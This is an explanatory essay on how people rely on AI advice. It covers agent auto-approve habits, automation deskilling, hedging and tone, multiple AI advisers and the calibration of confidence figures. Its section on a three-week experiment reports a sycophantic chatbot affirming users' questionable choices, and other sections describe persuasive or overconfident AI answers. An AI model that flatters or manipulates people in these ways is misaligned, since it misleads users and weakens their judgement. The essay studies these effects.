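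Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that more experienced users more often let the agent run without manual approval. Blockchain News reported that new users used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in roughly 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the agent's work in response to one message.) According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users interrupted particularly when something seemed unusual.

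Experienced users therefore seem to supervise the agent differently, but not necessarily less. Someone asked to approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission. With auto-approve on, they can stop it only by interrupting, so some of the extra interruptions may just replace refusals. The change could also be sensible by the bookkeeper's rule. Many of an agent's actions are harmless or easy to undo, so approving each one takes more attention than the damage it prevents would justify. Rates of approval and interruption can't show whether users check too little. That would require knowing how many harmful actions got through and how many of those a careful user would have stopped.

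They also can't show that experience caused the change. The auto-approve figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Someone who joined the next day would have needed almost five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time Anthropic published in February 2026. People who use the tool that heavily may have been more willing to let it run from the start. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* suggests that some of the rise may also come from people adjusting the settings to suit themselves as they get to know the product, since every user starts with manual approval.

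Anthropic has some evidence that users' habits changed as well as the software. Between late September and early January, the 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth and didn't jump when Anthropic released a new model, which Anthropic takes as a sign that trust was building. But only one turn in a thousand runs that long, so this is a poor guide to how most people use the tool.

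### Why supervising is poor practice

Bainbridge's main argument is that automation takes away the practice people need to deal with its failures. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who mostly watches the machine and has to take over if something goes wrong.

Taking over from a machine requires manual skill. When an experienced operator moves a chemical process to a new level, he makes few adjustments and the output moves there smoothly. A beginner overshoots, corrects too far and sends the output swinging around the target. These skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of when to adjust and by how much. An operator who has spent a long time watching the machine may therefore have become a beginner again. When he takes over, he can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own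 clumsy correction. He also takes over when something unusual has happened, so he needs more skill than normal.

Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people rarely use it. Bainbridge gives the example of a school subject someone passed an exam in and hasn't thought about since. Operators also learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing what happens, which classroom teaching can't replace. Bainbridge reports a concern that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills.

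Operators also need to know what the process is doing at the moment. Those who controlled a process by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who suddenly has to take over doesn't have that time. A lawyer who has an AI system draft a contract is in a similar position when the other side's lawyer phones with a question about clause 14. Even if she is excellent at her job, she didn't write the clause and doesn't remember why it is there.

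Even an operator who stays skilled may not be able to check a computer's decisions. Bainbridge asks how a person can judge whether those decisions are right if the computer was installed because it makes better decisions than people do. The operator can see whether a decision looks acceptable, but a wrong decision can look acceptable too. This is a serious problem for anyone who must approve the recommendations of an AI system that outperforms them.

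Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. She suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them time on a simulator.

Her paper is an argument backed by studies of other questions, and it includes no experiment in which people lost a skill through automation. It also concerns people who control physical processes, and the loss could be smaller or larger for people who take advice from an AI. A doctor is still practising if she reads each scan before seeing the machine's answer, but she may get almost no practice from the same number of scans if she reads the answer first.

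*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* mentions a study by Riedl and Bogert that followed chess players' use of AI feedback over time. Some players improved and others stagnated, depending on how they chose to engage with the feedback. This suggests that regular use doesn't have to weaken judgement, but the players who chose well might have improved anyway. The four-week study of news judgements found that talking to a chatbot built no lasting skill at telling true stories from false ones, but that doesn't by itself show that people lost any skill they already had.

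Comparing professionals before and after their workplace adopts AI has a similar weakness. If their unaided work gets worse, loss of practice is one explanation, but they may also be facing harder cases, working longer hours or working unaided only on cases the AI can't handle. A stronger test would randomly assign some professionals to use the AI for several months and the rest to work without it, then give both groups the same new cases to complete without AI.

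### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Good judgement includes knowing when one doesn't have an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice affects this. In five experiments with 3,132 people in total, participants received six difficult questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them.

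The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. Following it without much thought therefore couldn't give good results, though it can when an adviser is usually right.

In the first four experiments in the table, participants with access to AI could ask for advice on each question. In the fourth, the researchers also reminded everyone before each question of any money at stake. In the fifth, the advice appeared automatically. Where money was at stake, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

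| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (314 people) | no | 36% | 6% |
| Second (310) | no | 44% | 3% |
| Third (812) | no | 17% | 1% |
| Third | yes | 21% | 2% |
| Fourth (843) | no | 32% | 2% |
| Fourth | yes | 41% | 8% |
| Fifth (853) | no | 35% | 1% |
| Fifth | yes | 39% | 7% |

Participants with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. In the third experiment, without money at stake, they were correct 10% of the time, compared with 28% for those without AI. Average confidence was 75.9 with AI and 29.6 without it.

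The money helped a little. In the fourth experiment, it reduced the average number of requests for advice from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six and raised accuracy among people with AI from 11% to 16%, but they were still less accurate than people without AI. The results didn't support Marcoccia and colleagues' prediction that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on willingness to say "I don't know". In the fourth experiment, money raised that willingness by similar amounts with and without AI.

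Marcoccia and colleagues write that "merely having access" to AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers. The phrase is a little misleading because participants with access asked for advice on about five of the six questions, so most of them had read an answer before deciding whether they knew one.

Their larger claim is that AI may change the threshold at which people decide they know enough to answer. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that people believed wrong advice and their threshold did not move. With 10 cents to win or lose, it pays to answer whenever the chance of being right is better than even. In the third experiment, participants with AI and money at stake had an average confidence of 73.5. If that is read as a percentage, most of them had good reason to answer by their own estimate, though they were right only 17% of the time. Comparing people who felt equally confident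 with and without AI would help separate the two explanations by showing which group declined to answer more often.

If people have become too willing to answer, reminding them that they can say "I don't know" might help. If they instead believe the advice too readily, they need better signs of when it is likely to be wrong.

The experiments also don't measure how often AI systems mislead people in general. Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on three stronger models, including GPT-5.5. All three failed the hardest question but were often right on the others. The experiments show that a fluent answer can make people less willing to admit ignorance the first time they see it, but because each participant answered only six questions, they can't show whether repeated use does the same.

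Marcoccia and colleagues compare their findings with Shaw and Nave's (2026) research on "cognitive surrender". Shaw and Nave secretly varied how accurate an AI system was. Participants who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, even after it had made errors. Neither payment for accuracy nor time pressure eliminated the pattern. By contrast, Dietvorst's participants lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err, perhaps because they saw the correct results, which made its errors hard to miss.

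### Copying a plan and feeling more capable

A person who asks a chatbot for an essay or a plan can copy some of the text, rewrite some and ignore the rest. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, studied this by asking people to list the steps they would take to organise events such as a camping trip or a team-building retreat. In the first study, 200 participants could request a plan ChatGPT had written. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 300 participants to receive such advice or not. They measured reliance by how closely a participant's text resembled the advice.

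The researchers had removed one key step from each of ChatGPT's plans. Participants had a reason to look for gaps because the most complete plan for each event won $10. The instructions also warned them that such systems can make mistakes and advised them to consider checking important information. Those who chose to obtain or rely on the advice wrote more detailed plans, probably because ChatGPT's text was long, but they failed to check it thoroughly and left out key information, which is an error of omission. A long, orderly list looks complete, so someone who starts from it may never ask what a camping trip requires. It is less certain that the advice caused the gaps, because people who choose to copy a plan may also be less careful planners.

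The evidence on confidence is stronger. In the first study, people requested advice more when they had less confidence in themselves and more in the AI system. In the second, where people were randomly assigned to receive advice or not, receiving it raised their confidence in the system and in their own planning. They may have been right that their plans had improved. But people who feel more capable because of text a machine wrote could easily overestimate what they can do without it.

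This is more likely if she doesn't realise how much she relied on the machine. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, gave 342 undergraduates at a Chinese university reasoning and information-evaluation tasks. A third worked alone, a third could discuss each task with ChatGPT, and a third had the same option but answered a short reflection prompt before giving a final answer. Everyone gave a first answer before any help, and Ren used the chat logs to measure how far students followed the advice.

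Students who used ChatGPT without the reflection prompt accepted 62.4% of its wrong recommendations, and the prompt cut this to 39.7%. Using ChatGPT without the prompt also made students more confident in their final answers. These students judged their own reliance poorly, scoring 0.41 on Ren's index of how well students' impressions matched their behaviour, compared with 0.59 for students who had the prompt. They also tended more to take credit for right answers and blame ChatGPT or the task for wrong ones, scoring 0.42 on a second index, compared with 0.21 for students who had the prompt.

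A student who takes credit for ChatGPT's right answers will overestimate her ability at the task, and if she blames ChatGPT for the wrong ones, she won't learn much from them. But the typical student finished the experiment in about 43 minutes, and Ren doesn't claim that it shows anything about long-term learning.

### How the changes could reinforce one another

Together, these concerns suggest a loop in which people check less as use becomes routine, and so get less practice. Their judgement would then weaken, leading them to rely more on the adviser and check even less. The evidence is much stronger for some of these links than for others.

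| Link | Evidence | Does it show cause? |
|---|---|---|
| A steady aid and competing tasks lead to poorer checking | Parasuraman and colleagues varied both | Yes, within a few sessions of simulated flight |
| Less checking means less practice | True where checking means doing the task oneself | Mostly a matter of definition |
| Less practice weakens judgement | Bainbridge's argument, and the study of chess players | No, though it is plausible |
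| Weaker judgement leads to more reliance | Less confident people asked for more advice in Colombatto and colleagues' first study | No, and it concerns confidence, not ability |
| Advice raises confidence and makes people readier to answer | Experiments by Colombatto, Marcoccia and their colleagues | Yes, within one session |

The last row shows that advice made people feel more capable, which complicates the loop. A user could lose skill without coming to doubt herself, so she might not know that anything was wrong and would have no particular reason to practise. She might also reject good advice because she overrates herself, which would make her rely on the adviser less.

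An obvious failure can also interrupt the loop by lowering trust for a while, but a user who checks less will notice fewer failures.

The bookkeeper shows how the loop could work even if she makes a sensible decision at each step. Suppose the software misreads 4% of invoices. With her original skill, she catches 80% of mistakes, so a check saves 0.04 × 0.8 × $200 = $6.40 and is worth its $4 cost. After a busy year of checking very little, she catches only 40%. A check now saves $3.20, less than it costs, so she is right to stop checking. Each invoice then costs her an average of $8, all from mistakes, compared with $5.60 when she checked every invoice with her original skill ($4 for the check and $1.60 for the mistakes she missed).

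## How wording, explanations and manner affect reliance

Someone who has stopped checking an adviser's answers can still judge them by how they are written. A page of reasons looks like more work than a single line, and "it is" sounds surer than "it might be". Users infer from such features how likely an answer is to be right, then accept it, reject it or look further. This often works with human advisers, because people usually struggle to write a detailed page about a subject they know little about, but a language model can write one even when its answer is wrong.

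### Explanations and length

Explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether it is right or wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, which tested explanations on three datasets with a system about as accurate as the participants. People using the system did better than either people or the system alone, but explanations added no further improvement. Designers often add explanations hoping they will help users spot bad advice. For example, if a system reports a fracture and points to a scratch on the film, the doctor can see the mistake.

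Earlier studies had found that explanations improved decisions, but only where the AI system alone outperformed both the person alone and the person working with it. Accepting more advice then helps even people who, like the trainee reading X-rays, can't tell right advice from wrong. Better decisions therefore don't prove that the explanations helped anyone spot a mistake.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with explanations from a language model in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right in about two-thirds of the student cases and nearly three-quarters of the income cases. Some participants saw only the prediction, and the rest also read an explanation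 in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

In a study by Marusich and colleagues, people followed an AI's prediction more often when a neutral explanation came with it, but their decisions were no more accurate. Much of the increase seemed to come from people following wrong predictions. That finding is weaker evidence than the main result because the analysis was exploratory. But participants learned after each of the 20 cases whether their answer had been right, which gave them a better chance to notice misleading explanations than most users get.

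The extremely persuasive explanations, which used exaggerated and manipulative language, did not clearly make people follow the predictions more, and people took much longer to decide. Perhaps participants noticed that someone was trying to persuade them, which a neutral explanation would not have made them suspect.

Length can also make an answer more convincing. Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured people's confidence in language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' default explanations. Longer explanations increased their confidence further, even when the answers were no more accurate.

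Steyvers and colleagues then adjusted the explanations to reflect how confident the model was in each answer. People's confidence moved closer to the model's, and they came closer to distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones as well as the model did. So wording can also help people judge an answer if it varies with something that predicts accuracy, though the length of an explanation usually doesn't.

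### Detail and tone

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied the detail and tone of AI responses. The 304 participants used a slider to rate how likely a factual claim was to be true, or how far they agreed with an opinion, then read an AI response and rated it again. Detailed responses contained at least two sources, two facts and two statistics, while brief ones had one source, one fact and at most one statistic. The tone was hedged ("might", "I'm not sure"), neutral or assertive ("undoubtedly").

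In the fact-checking task, the AI response was always right, though participants didn't know this. Their share of right answers rose from 63% to 80% after they read the response, and they moved an average of 15.4 points towards the AI's position on the 100-point slider. They were still wrong one time in five, which is underreliance. Some of this came from misreading, since participants misidentified which side the response supported in about 10% of all trials.

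People's opinions moved by an average of 10.9 points, and agreement with the response rose from 50% to 65%. People were less likely to change sides on an opinion than on a fact. The opinions had no correct answer, so these figures show how much the responses influenced people but not whether people relied on them too much.

Detailed responses moved people further than brief ones and made them more likely to change sides. The effect of tone was less simple.

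| Tone | Average move towards the AI's position | Responses after which people moved away from it | Self-rated influence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 points | 23% | 57 |
| Neutral | 15.6 points | 18% | 63 |
| Assertive | 13.2 points | 17% | 62 |

Neutral wording moved people most, followed by assertive and then hedged wording. Neutral wording also made people more likely to change sides than hedged wording did, but assertive wording didn't clearly do so. Wu and colleagues compared the neutral and assertive tones only with the hedged one, so it is less certain that neutral wording moves people more than assertive wording. The language model wrote in a neutral tone unless the researchers told it otherwise, so ordinary users may already be getting the most persuasive of the three.

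The effects of detail and tone are averaged over both tasks and could differ between facts and opinions. The experiment also didn't test whether people would believe detailed falsehoods as readily, because the fact-checking responses were always right. Wu and colleagues cite work by Danry's group in which misleading AI explanations persuaded people more than accurate ones did.

### What a hedge costs

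A hedge at the start of an answer can almost stop people from relying on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that opened with different phrases. The table gives some of their results.

| Opening words | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
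| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses for each phrase, so small differences mean little. For example, "I am sure it's" scored 84%, four points less than "I'm sure it's". The gap between the hedged and the confident phrases is much too large to be due to chance.

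People also relied on answers worded "I would answer it's" about two-thirds of the time, although the phrase doesn't indicate the model's confidence. They seem to find the absence of a hedge mildly reassuring. This is a poor inference if language models leave out hedges by default, as Wu and colleagues found when they prepared their responses.

Hedging can reduce overreliance. According to Wu and colleagues, a study by Kim's group found that first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong AI suggestions. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) cites a similar result from an AI search engine, where first-person hedges lowered people's trust and their agreement with the system's answers.

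Less agreement is an improvement only when the answer is wrong. When the answer is right, a hedge can cause underreliance. How much this costs depends on which answers carry the hedges. Suppose a system is right on 80 of 100 questions, and its users accept 90% of its plain answers but only 50% of its hedged ones. In this invented example, hedging has the following effects:

| Answers with a hedge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
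|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 18 |
| All 100 | 40 | 10 |
| 20 answers, half of them wrong | 68 | 14 |

If the system hedges everything, users avoid 8 wrong answers but give up 32 right ones. If it hedges only the 20 doubtful answers, they avoid 4 wrong answers and give up 4 right ones. A user who gives up a right answer may lose only a few minutes if she looks it up, but the harm is greater if she guesses.

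Wu and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence that hedging can keep people from accepting correct answers. People moved less towards hedged responses and more often moved away from them, although half of all the responses were correct statements of fact. These figures also cover opinions, so they don't show exactly how often hedging kept people from accepting a correct answer.

### How people combine two forecasts

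Wording also affects how people combine a second opinion with the first. In eight studies with 7,334 participants, Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022), in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, found that people tend to average forecasts given as numbers, but are more likely to "count" forecasts given in words, treating agreement as a reason for a more extreme conclusion. Teigen and colleagues (2022), in *Combining verbal forecasts*, give an example about shares. When two advisers each put the chance of a rise at 60% to 69%, most people kept to that range. When both called a rise "rather likely", many people concluded that it was "quite likely" or "very likely". Two forecasts of "rather unlikely" likewise led people towards "quite unlikely".

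One proposed explanation is that words such as "likely" suggest that the event will happen as well as indicating a probability, so two of them seem to suggest it more strongly. Another is that people know how to average two numbers, but how to average two phrases is less obvious. Chicago Booth's *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds* reports that Mislavsky and Gaertig tested several explanations and found no strong evidence for any one of them. Participants probably didn't think a second verbal forecast gave them more new information than a second number would have.

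Whether a second forecast should make someone more certain depends on the evidence behind it. If two advisers who both say 70% have read the same report, the second adds little, and 70% remains a sensible estimate. Now suppose they used separate evidence about an event that was otherwise as likely as not. Each forecast then multiplies the odds by 7/3, giving

(7/3) × (7/3) = 49/9

These odds correspond to a probability of 49/58, or about 84%. Someone who averages the two forecasts would therefore be too cautious.

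Strueder and Windschitl (2024), in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, tested whether people notice when advisors have separate evidence. In the first of their two studies, 241 participants estimated a tennis pair's chance of winning from the forecasts of two fictional scouts. Either both scouts had watched both players, or each had watched a different one. Across the two studies, people moved closer to certainty when the scouts had separate evidence, as they should. They also generally moved closer to certainty when the forecasts were in words rather than numbers, whether the scouts' evidence was shared or separate.

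Earlier research had found that people mostly ignore overlap between advisers' evidence, but Strueder and Windschitl made the overlap unusually easy to see. None of these studies used AI advisers. Overlap is usually much harder to judge with them, because users can't easily tell how much training material two chatbots share. If both chatbots reply "probably" to the same question, a user could become nearly certain based on a single source that both had learned from.

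### Agreement among AI advisers

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied how people use advice from several AI systems at once. In their first experiment, 260 people each judged 50 cases, with advice from one, three or five systems that were each right 70% of the time. Depending on their group, they predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. They answered each case before and after reading the advice.

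Participants made more accurate decisions with three advisers than with one in the income and dating tasks. In the income task, average accuracy rose from about 71% to 74%. Five advisers did not clearly improve accuracy over one in any task. Participants did not consistently rely more on larger panels, but they responded strongly to whether the advisers in a panel agreed. The table compares unanimous panels of three with panels split two to one, counting the majority's answer as the advice.

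| Task | Wrong first answer corrected after right advice: unanimous | Split | Right first answer kept against wrong advice: unanimous | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

Unanimous panels led people to correct more mistakes but also to abandon more right answers. Some participants wrote that repeated similar opinions felt like pressure, while others reasoned that the majority was more likely to be correct.

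Participants seem to have given too much weight to agreement among the systems, though it was reasonable to consider it, since the systems were highly accurate when all five gave the same answer. When participants had first disagreed with a panel of three about someone's income, they switched 84% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 44% if it was split. Yet their final answers were only slightly more accurate with a unanimous panel (57% right) than with a split one (51%).

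One reason may be that Tsuchiya and Baba trained all the systems on the same 500 cases, so the systems probably erred on some of the same cases. A participant's disagreement could also have been a useful warning that the case was unusual.

When five systems gave advice, one dissenting answer made people less likely to follow the majority in the reoffending and dating tasks, but they were still more accurate than before they read the advice. When the systems split three to two, the advice did not clearly improve accuracy. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that so much disagreement confused people.

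In a second experiment, the researchers gave the systems a more human-like presentation. Participants found the advice more useful in some tasks, but on average they felt no more pressure to conform, and their decisions were no more or less accurate.

### Warmth and tailored explanations

Evidence is mixed on whether tailoring advice to people makes it more persuasive. Yazan and colleagues cite one study in which a personalised version of GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans, and another, with 77,000 participants, in which personalisation was ineffective.

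In their own experiment, the researchers told 407 people in the United Kingdom about a fictional city that planned to install a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and participants decided whether to approve this budget. Participants then questioned an AI assistant that argued against the experts' assessment. Everyone received the same arguments, but the delivery varied. The warm version praised the user's questions and used emojis. The tailored version explained its points using the person's work, studies or hobbies.

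The plain assistant, which was neither warm nor tailored, lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only tailoring reduced this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. An assistant that was both warm and tailored was about as persuasive as the plain one, and the 3.6-point difference between them could easily be due to chance.

Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and personal references may have looked like attempts to persuade. Tailored answers were also about 21 words longer and used analogies that added nothing about the budget, which may have diluted the arguments. When the researchers accounted for length and readability, warmth and tailoring no longer had clear separate effects.

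Neither warmth nor tailoring detectably changed what people decided. Of those who first approved the budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after the conversation, depending on the group. Warmth and tailoring also had no clear effect on trust. People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly considered the assistant less competent but followed it more, another case in which greater reliance did not accompany greater trust.

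Yazan and colleagues think their results suggest that people defer to an AI assistant more readily than to an expert. The design doesn't establish this, because the assistant had the last word and the experts couldn't reply. A person with the same arguments might have changed just as many minds. The decisions to reject the budget weren't overreliance, since the researchers wrote the scenario so that neither side was correct.

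### Personalisation over several days

*Tailored to you* followed 992 people who discussed relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot was given no information about them. Another group's chatbot could use summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third group's had a summary of a long survey they had filled in.

After the first session, both personalised groups reported being less willing to take the chatbot's advice than the non-personalised group. The version with memory had nothing to remember yet, so its use of personal information can't explain the difference. The researchers think the cause may be its instructions on how to personalise answers. Willingness to take the advice then rose slightly from session to session in all three groups.

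At the end of the study, participants received AI suggestions for alternative uses of a household item, some of them impossible. Participants with personalised chatbots accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than other participants did. Those whose chatbot had remembered earlier conversations accepted more of the plausible suggestions, but this result was exploratory.

By the end of the study, participants were more comfortable seeking advice from a chatbot than from an acquaintance, a friend or an expert. Those with the memory-based or unpersonalised chatbot had become less comfortable asking other people for advice, but those whose chatbot used the survey had not. Since everyone talked to a chatbot, it is hard to know how much of the decline the conversations caused.

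### Flattery over three weeks

A sycophantic AI system agrees with users and affirms their views even when that isn't warranted. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report a three-week experiment with 1,364 people in the United States. They randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, often involving questionable choices such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

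Participants felt better understood by the sycophantic chatbot than by the neutral one, and found its conversations more helpful. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks. Participants generally still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. This small difference appeared early and seemed to come from feeling understood rather than from feeling more certain.

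People also reported stronger intentions to act on the sycophantic chatbot's advice. Intending to follow advice is weaker evidence of reliance than following it, especially when the advice is to do what the person had already planned.

In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 500 people briefly tried all three kinds of chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. People who preferred it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose the other chatbots to say theirs gave the most useful advice.

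The usual measures of reliance would miss much of flattery's influence. Suppose a man has decided to skip a friend's wedding, and a chatbot tells him he is right. His decision stays the same, so neither the switching rate nor the weight of advice changes. But he may be less likely to reconsider or to ask anyone else. In a study of 592 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that those who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly than those who had talked to a neutral one that they had discussed their problem enough. They also expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand.

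## How an AI system's confidence figures are calculated

A number such as "fracture, 80%" looks more like a measurement than a confident tone does. Sometimes it is one, because someone has compared the system's earlier scores with what turned out to be true. But a language model may also have written the number after its answer without anyone checking it, and a user who sees only the 80% can't tell which is the case.

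### Scores for a choice among answers

A system that sorts images into categories calculates a raw score z for each category, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. The usual formula for category i is

probability of i = e^(z_i) / (sum of e^z over all categories)

If "fracture" has a raw score of 2.2 and "no fracture" has 0, the probabilities are about 90% and 10%. Designers often show users these probabilities directly. In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) displayed them as numbers and coloured bars beside the suggested names of plants and animals. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) used darker shades of green for more probable categories.

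The formula does not ensure that the system is right in 90% of the cases where it gives 90% confidence. To bring confidence closer to accuracy, developers can rescale the probabilities using cases held out of training. In temperature scaling, they raise each probability to the power 1/T, then divide each result by the total so that they add up to 100%. They choose the value of T that best fits the held-out cases. With T = 2, probabilities of 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%.

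The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also lists histogram binning, which groups held-out cases with similar scores and replaces each score with the share of its group that the system got right. If the system was right on 70% of the cases it scored near 90%, it will show 70% when it scores a new case near 90%.

Language models also calculate probabilities, but for the next word or piece of a word. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the letter "B" can serve as a confidence score. This works less well for longer answers, because the model could word the same answer in many ways. Outsiders often can't get these probabilities. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested 19 language models through their suppliers' programming interfaces, and none returned usable probabilities.

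Another way to calculate confidence is to ask the model the same question several times. If seven of ten replies give the same answer, that answer scores 70%. This takes ten times as much computation as asking once, and the score measures consistency, so a mistake the model makes every time scores 100%. The survey describes a method by Chen and Mueller that combines this agreement score with the model's assessment of its own answer. Their method identified wrong answers from GPT-3 and ChatGPT better than the alternatives.

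The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models for a whole number from 0 to 100, and told them that 100 meant complete certainty and 25 meant a random guess among four options. The model generates this number in the same way as the rest of its answer.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper in favor of a different kind of model, argues that language models have learned how people express confidence but not how often those people are right. This is a good reason to test the confidence figures that models write, but it doesn't show that the figures must be wrong. The survey cites research in which models trained on human feedback wrote confidence scores that were more reliable than their underlying probabilities.

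Confidence figures can also contradict one another. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated four answers to each question, only one of which could be right, so their confidence should have totalled 100%. Depending on how the researchers measured confidence, the average total was about 198% to 315% when they presented the answers as the model's own, and about 135% to 243% when they presented them as the user's.

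### Building a range from past errors

For a numerical estimate, the simplest range comes from the system's record. Suppose the café manager compares 19 days of forecasts with demand, which she knows because she counts the customers she has to turn away. Sorted by size and ignoring direction, the errors are:

0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12

For a 90% range, she takes the 18th error, which is 10 lunches, and subtracts it from and adds it to the forecast. A forecast of 60 then has a range of 50 to 70.

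She uses the 18th-smallest error because tomorrow's error will bring the total to 20. If tomorrow is like the other days, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th in size. In 18 of those 20 places, it is no larger than the current 18th-smallest error, so the probability is 18/20, or 90%.

She then checks the range against ten new days.

| Forecast | 90% range | Demand | Inside? |
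|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50–70 | 64 | yes |
| 55 | 45–65 | 52 | yes |
| 48 | 38–58 | 57 | yes |
| 62 | 52–72 | 50 | no |
| 70 | 60–80 | 75 | yes |
| 58 | 48–68 | 58 | yes |
| 61 | 51–71 | 66 | yes |
| 45 | 35–55 | 43 | yes |
| 66 | 56–76 | 79 | no |
| 59 | 49–69 | 55 | yes |

The range contained demand on eight of the ten days, so its coverage was 80%. This is only weak evidence that its true coverage is below 90%, since a range with 90% coverage would miss at least two days in ten about 26% of the time. If it contained demand on only 80 of the next 100 days, chance would be a poor explanation.

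### Quantiles and ensembles

The manager's range is always 20 lunches wide, even if Mondays are predictable and Saturdays aren't. Quantile prediction avoids this by training a model to forecast the upper and lower limits directly. For a 90% range, demand should fall below the lower limit on 5% of days and above the upper limit on 5%. To train the upper limit, developers penalize the model 19 times as heavily for each lunch by which demand exceeds the limit as for each lunch by which it falls short. The total penalty is lowest when demand exceeds the limit on one day in 20.

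An ensemble is a group of models that developers train separately, for example on different samples of the data. If ten models forecast between 57 and 63 lunches, the spread shows how much they disagree. It would be a poor range for tomorrow's demand because it leaves out chance variation in how many customers come in. Subramanian and colleagues say that deep neural networks have no well-established method for calculating confidence intervals, and they mention ensembles as one way researchers are trying to measure uncertainty in these networks.

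A language model can write a range directly, or a researcher can ask it for an estimate many times and use the spread of its answers. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) describes both methods and a way to correct the ranges afterwards.

### Conformal prediction

That correction is conformal prediction, which uses cases with known outcomes to adjust a system's ranges, however the system produced them. The manager's calculation with 19 errors was a simple version. For a system that already gives a lower limit L and an upper limit U, the steps are:

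1. Set aside n cases with known outcomes that the system did not see in training.
2. For each case, measure how far the outcome y fell outside the range: s = max(L − y, y − U).
3. Sort these scores and take the kth smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and α is the acceptable share of misses. Call this score q.
4. Change each new range to run from L − q to U + q.

Suppose the forecasting system gives a range of 55 to 65 lunches. If demand is 71, the score is 6 because the outcome is 6 lunches above the range, and if demand is 62, the score is −3 because the outcome is 3 lunches inside the nearer limit. With 19 cases and a target of 90%, k is again 18. If the 18th score, q, is 6, a new range of 55 to 65 becomes 49 to 71. A negative q would make the ranges narrower.

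This fixed correction makes little sense if some questions ask for percentages and others for salaries. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides each error by the width of the model's range. If the resulting multiplier, q, is 1.5, an estimate of 60 with a range 10 wide becomes 60 plus or minus 15.

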